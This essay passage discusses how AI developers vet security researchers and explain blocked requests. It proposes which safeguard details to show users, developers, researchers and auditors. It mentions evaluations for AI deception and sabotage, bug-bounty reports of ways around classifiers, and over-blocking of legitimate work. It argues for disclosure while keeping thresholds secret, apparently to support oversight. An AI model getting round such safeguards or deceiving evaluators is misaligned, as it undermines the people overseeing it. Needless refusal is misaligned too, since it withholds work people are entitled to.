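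That leaves people guessing. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reported passing the identity check and then reading that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". The researcher had joined Anthropic's programme without difficulty and suspected a bug. An unverified identity and an ineligible account are different problems with different remedies. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a member described losing access the day after getting it, without an explanation. Such posts can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI could safely tell applicants whether the obstacle was their document, their account or their country.

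An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed factors that could lead Anthropic to turn an organisation away, including the legal environment the organisation works in, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The current edition omits the list.

### What outside reviewers see

Outside reviewers can also get early access to a model without an explanation of its safeguards. Irregular and Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. Irregular measured its hacking ability, and Apollo looked for deception and sabotage. Neither task requires knowing how a classifier works. OpenAI also wrote an internal report on the model's safeguards, which its Safety Advisory Group used in deciding that they were sufficient. The public got a summary without the details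 that could help attackers.

Government institutes have had more direct access to safeguards. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute several early versions of its classifiers, and their testers found a range of weaknesses. CAISI also tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in June 2026. Comparing versions can show the effects of a change that users notice only as more or fewer refusals. But the public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict from Anthropic, and a report published by CAISI would carry more weight.

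Some outside experts also commented on the new rules for Fable 5's biology classifier before Anthropic retrained it. They could object to a badly drawn category before it blocked anyone's work.

Unlike a tester, who tries to break a safeguard, an auditor checks whether the company's claims about it are true. If Anthropic says that false positives are rare in biology, an auditor would need a random sample of blocked requests, the internal rules and the outcomes of complaints. None of the access described above clearly includes these. The European and Californian laws discussed earlier require fuller versions of some safety documents to exist, but these may not contain the individual cases behind their figures.

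Independent researchers mostly see what any developer sees. Anthropic invites them to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but doesn't promise them any information in return. The model was also awkward to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used the API got refusals, while those who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to see which answers came from Opus 4.8. If a classifier blocks 10 of 100 tasks and the model solves 80% of the rest, an evaluator who counts the blocks as failures will report a score of 72%.

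Anthropic has published one comparison that is useful to everyone. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and they scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. One small gap reveals little about toxicology, but figures like these show how much a safeguard reduces the model's performance for its users.

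### Objections to sorting people by role

Identity checks reduce privacy. Individual applicants to Anthropic's programme need a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the images under a contract that limits their use, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Criminals and hostile governments would still value a collection of identity documents from people who study cyberattacks. Mythos users also have to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days by default. These conditions may be reasonable for permission to do dangerous work, but nobody should have to submit a passport to learn why a safeguard blocked them.

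Vetting also leaves out independent and foreign researchers. Individuals can't apply for either company's tiers for offensive work, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Governments can also restrict access. When the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

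The companies can reply that individuals may join the lower tiers, and Anthropic planned to admit more overseas organisations, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers. Even if there are good reasons to exclude someone from a powerful model, they do not justify withholding explanations from that person. Learning that a request fell under "cyber" does not help a researcher in an excluded country attack anything.

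Members can also lend their access or have it stolen. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical key, which a thief can't copy remotely. Anthropic makes members replace API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, its Defense tier will no longer accept API keys. These measures stop thieves better than they stop a member who knowingly helps someone else. Against such members, Anthropic relies on monitoring and, in the higher tiers, background checks and limits on the number of users.

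A company can cancel stolen access more easily than it can replace a leaked threshold. Leaks also become more likely as more people know a secret. If each organisation that knows a detail has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five organisations (1 − 0.99^5) and about 87% with 200. The separation Dan-Cohen describes is therefore easier to maintain with a handful of reviewers than with hundreds of companies. This is a strong reason to give verified experts more permissions but disclose the mechanism to only a few reviewers.

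### One blocked request and four readers

Suppose a safeguard blocks a request to turn a known flaw in a shop's login page into a working attack. The shop's own security tester or a thief might have sent the request. The table shows proposed disclosures about the block for four people, including an anonymous user, whose identity the company hasn't checked.

| Disclosure | Anonymous user | Developer | Verified security researcher | Auditor |
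|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A public list of permitted and blocked security tasks, so they can choose another tool before starting | The same list, plus how fallbacks and suspensions work, because their product has to handle both | The same list, plus the limits of their tier, because they have to stay within them | The full internal rules, because the company may enforce something different from the public list |
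| Notice | A message and the name of the model that answered, so they don't mistake a weaker answer for the best available | A code on every affected response, because software can't rely on a message meant for people | The same code, plus whether their special access was on, because a wrong setting can look like a block | Records of a random sample of blocks, to check that users really got notices |
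| Reason | "Cybersecurity", which allows a complaint and tells a thief little | The category and a request number, to trace the fault to one feature or customer | Whether every tier bans the suspected activity or only theirs does, so they know if applying for another tier could help | The rule behind each sampled block and the result of any complaint, to count mistakes |
| Mechanism | An outline of the safeguards, because a threshold would mainly help with rewording | The same outline, because an attacker can open a developer account too | The same outline, because permission meets their need and a leaked threshold is hard to replace | Thresholds, signals and known weaknesses, in a secure setting, because they can't judge the safeguard without them |

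Giving the researcher this notice and reason would improve on current practice. When an approved member's request fails, Anthropic advises them to ask an administrator whether they have access, then to check that the work falls within their tier. Software could check their access immediately and often help them check the tier. A dishonest member would learn slightly more from each failed request, but the company knows who they are and can end their membership.

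Users should be ranked differently for permission than for disclosure. If the shop has authorised the test, the researcher should get the working attack but learn little about the classifier. The auditor should learn almost everything about the classifier, and does not need to be able to attack a shop to do the job.
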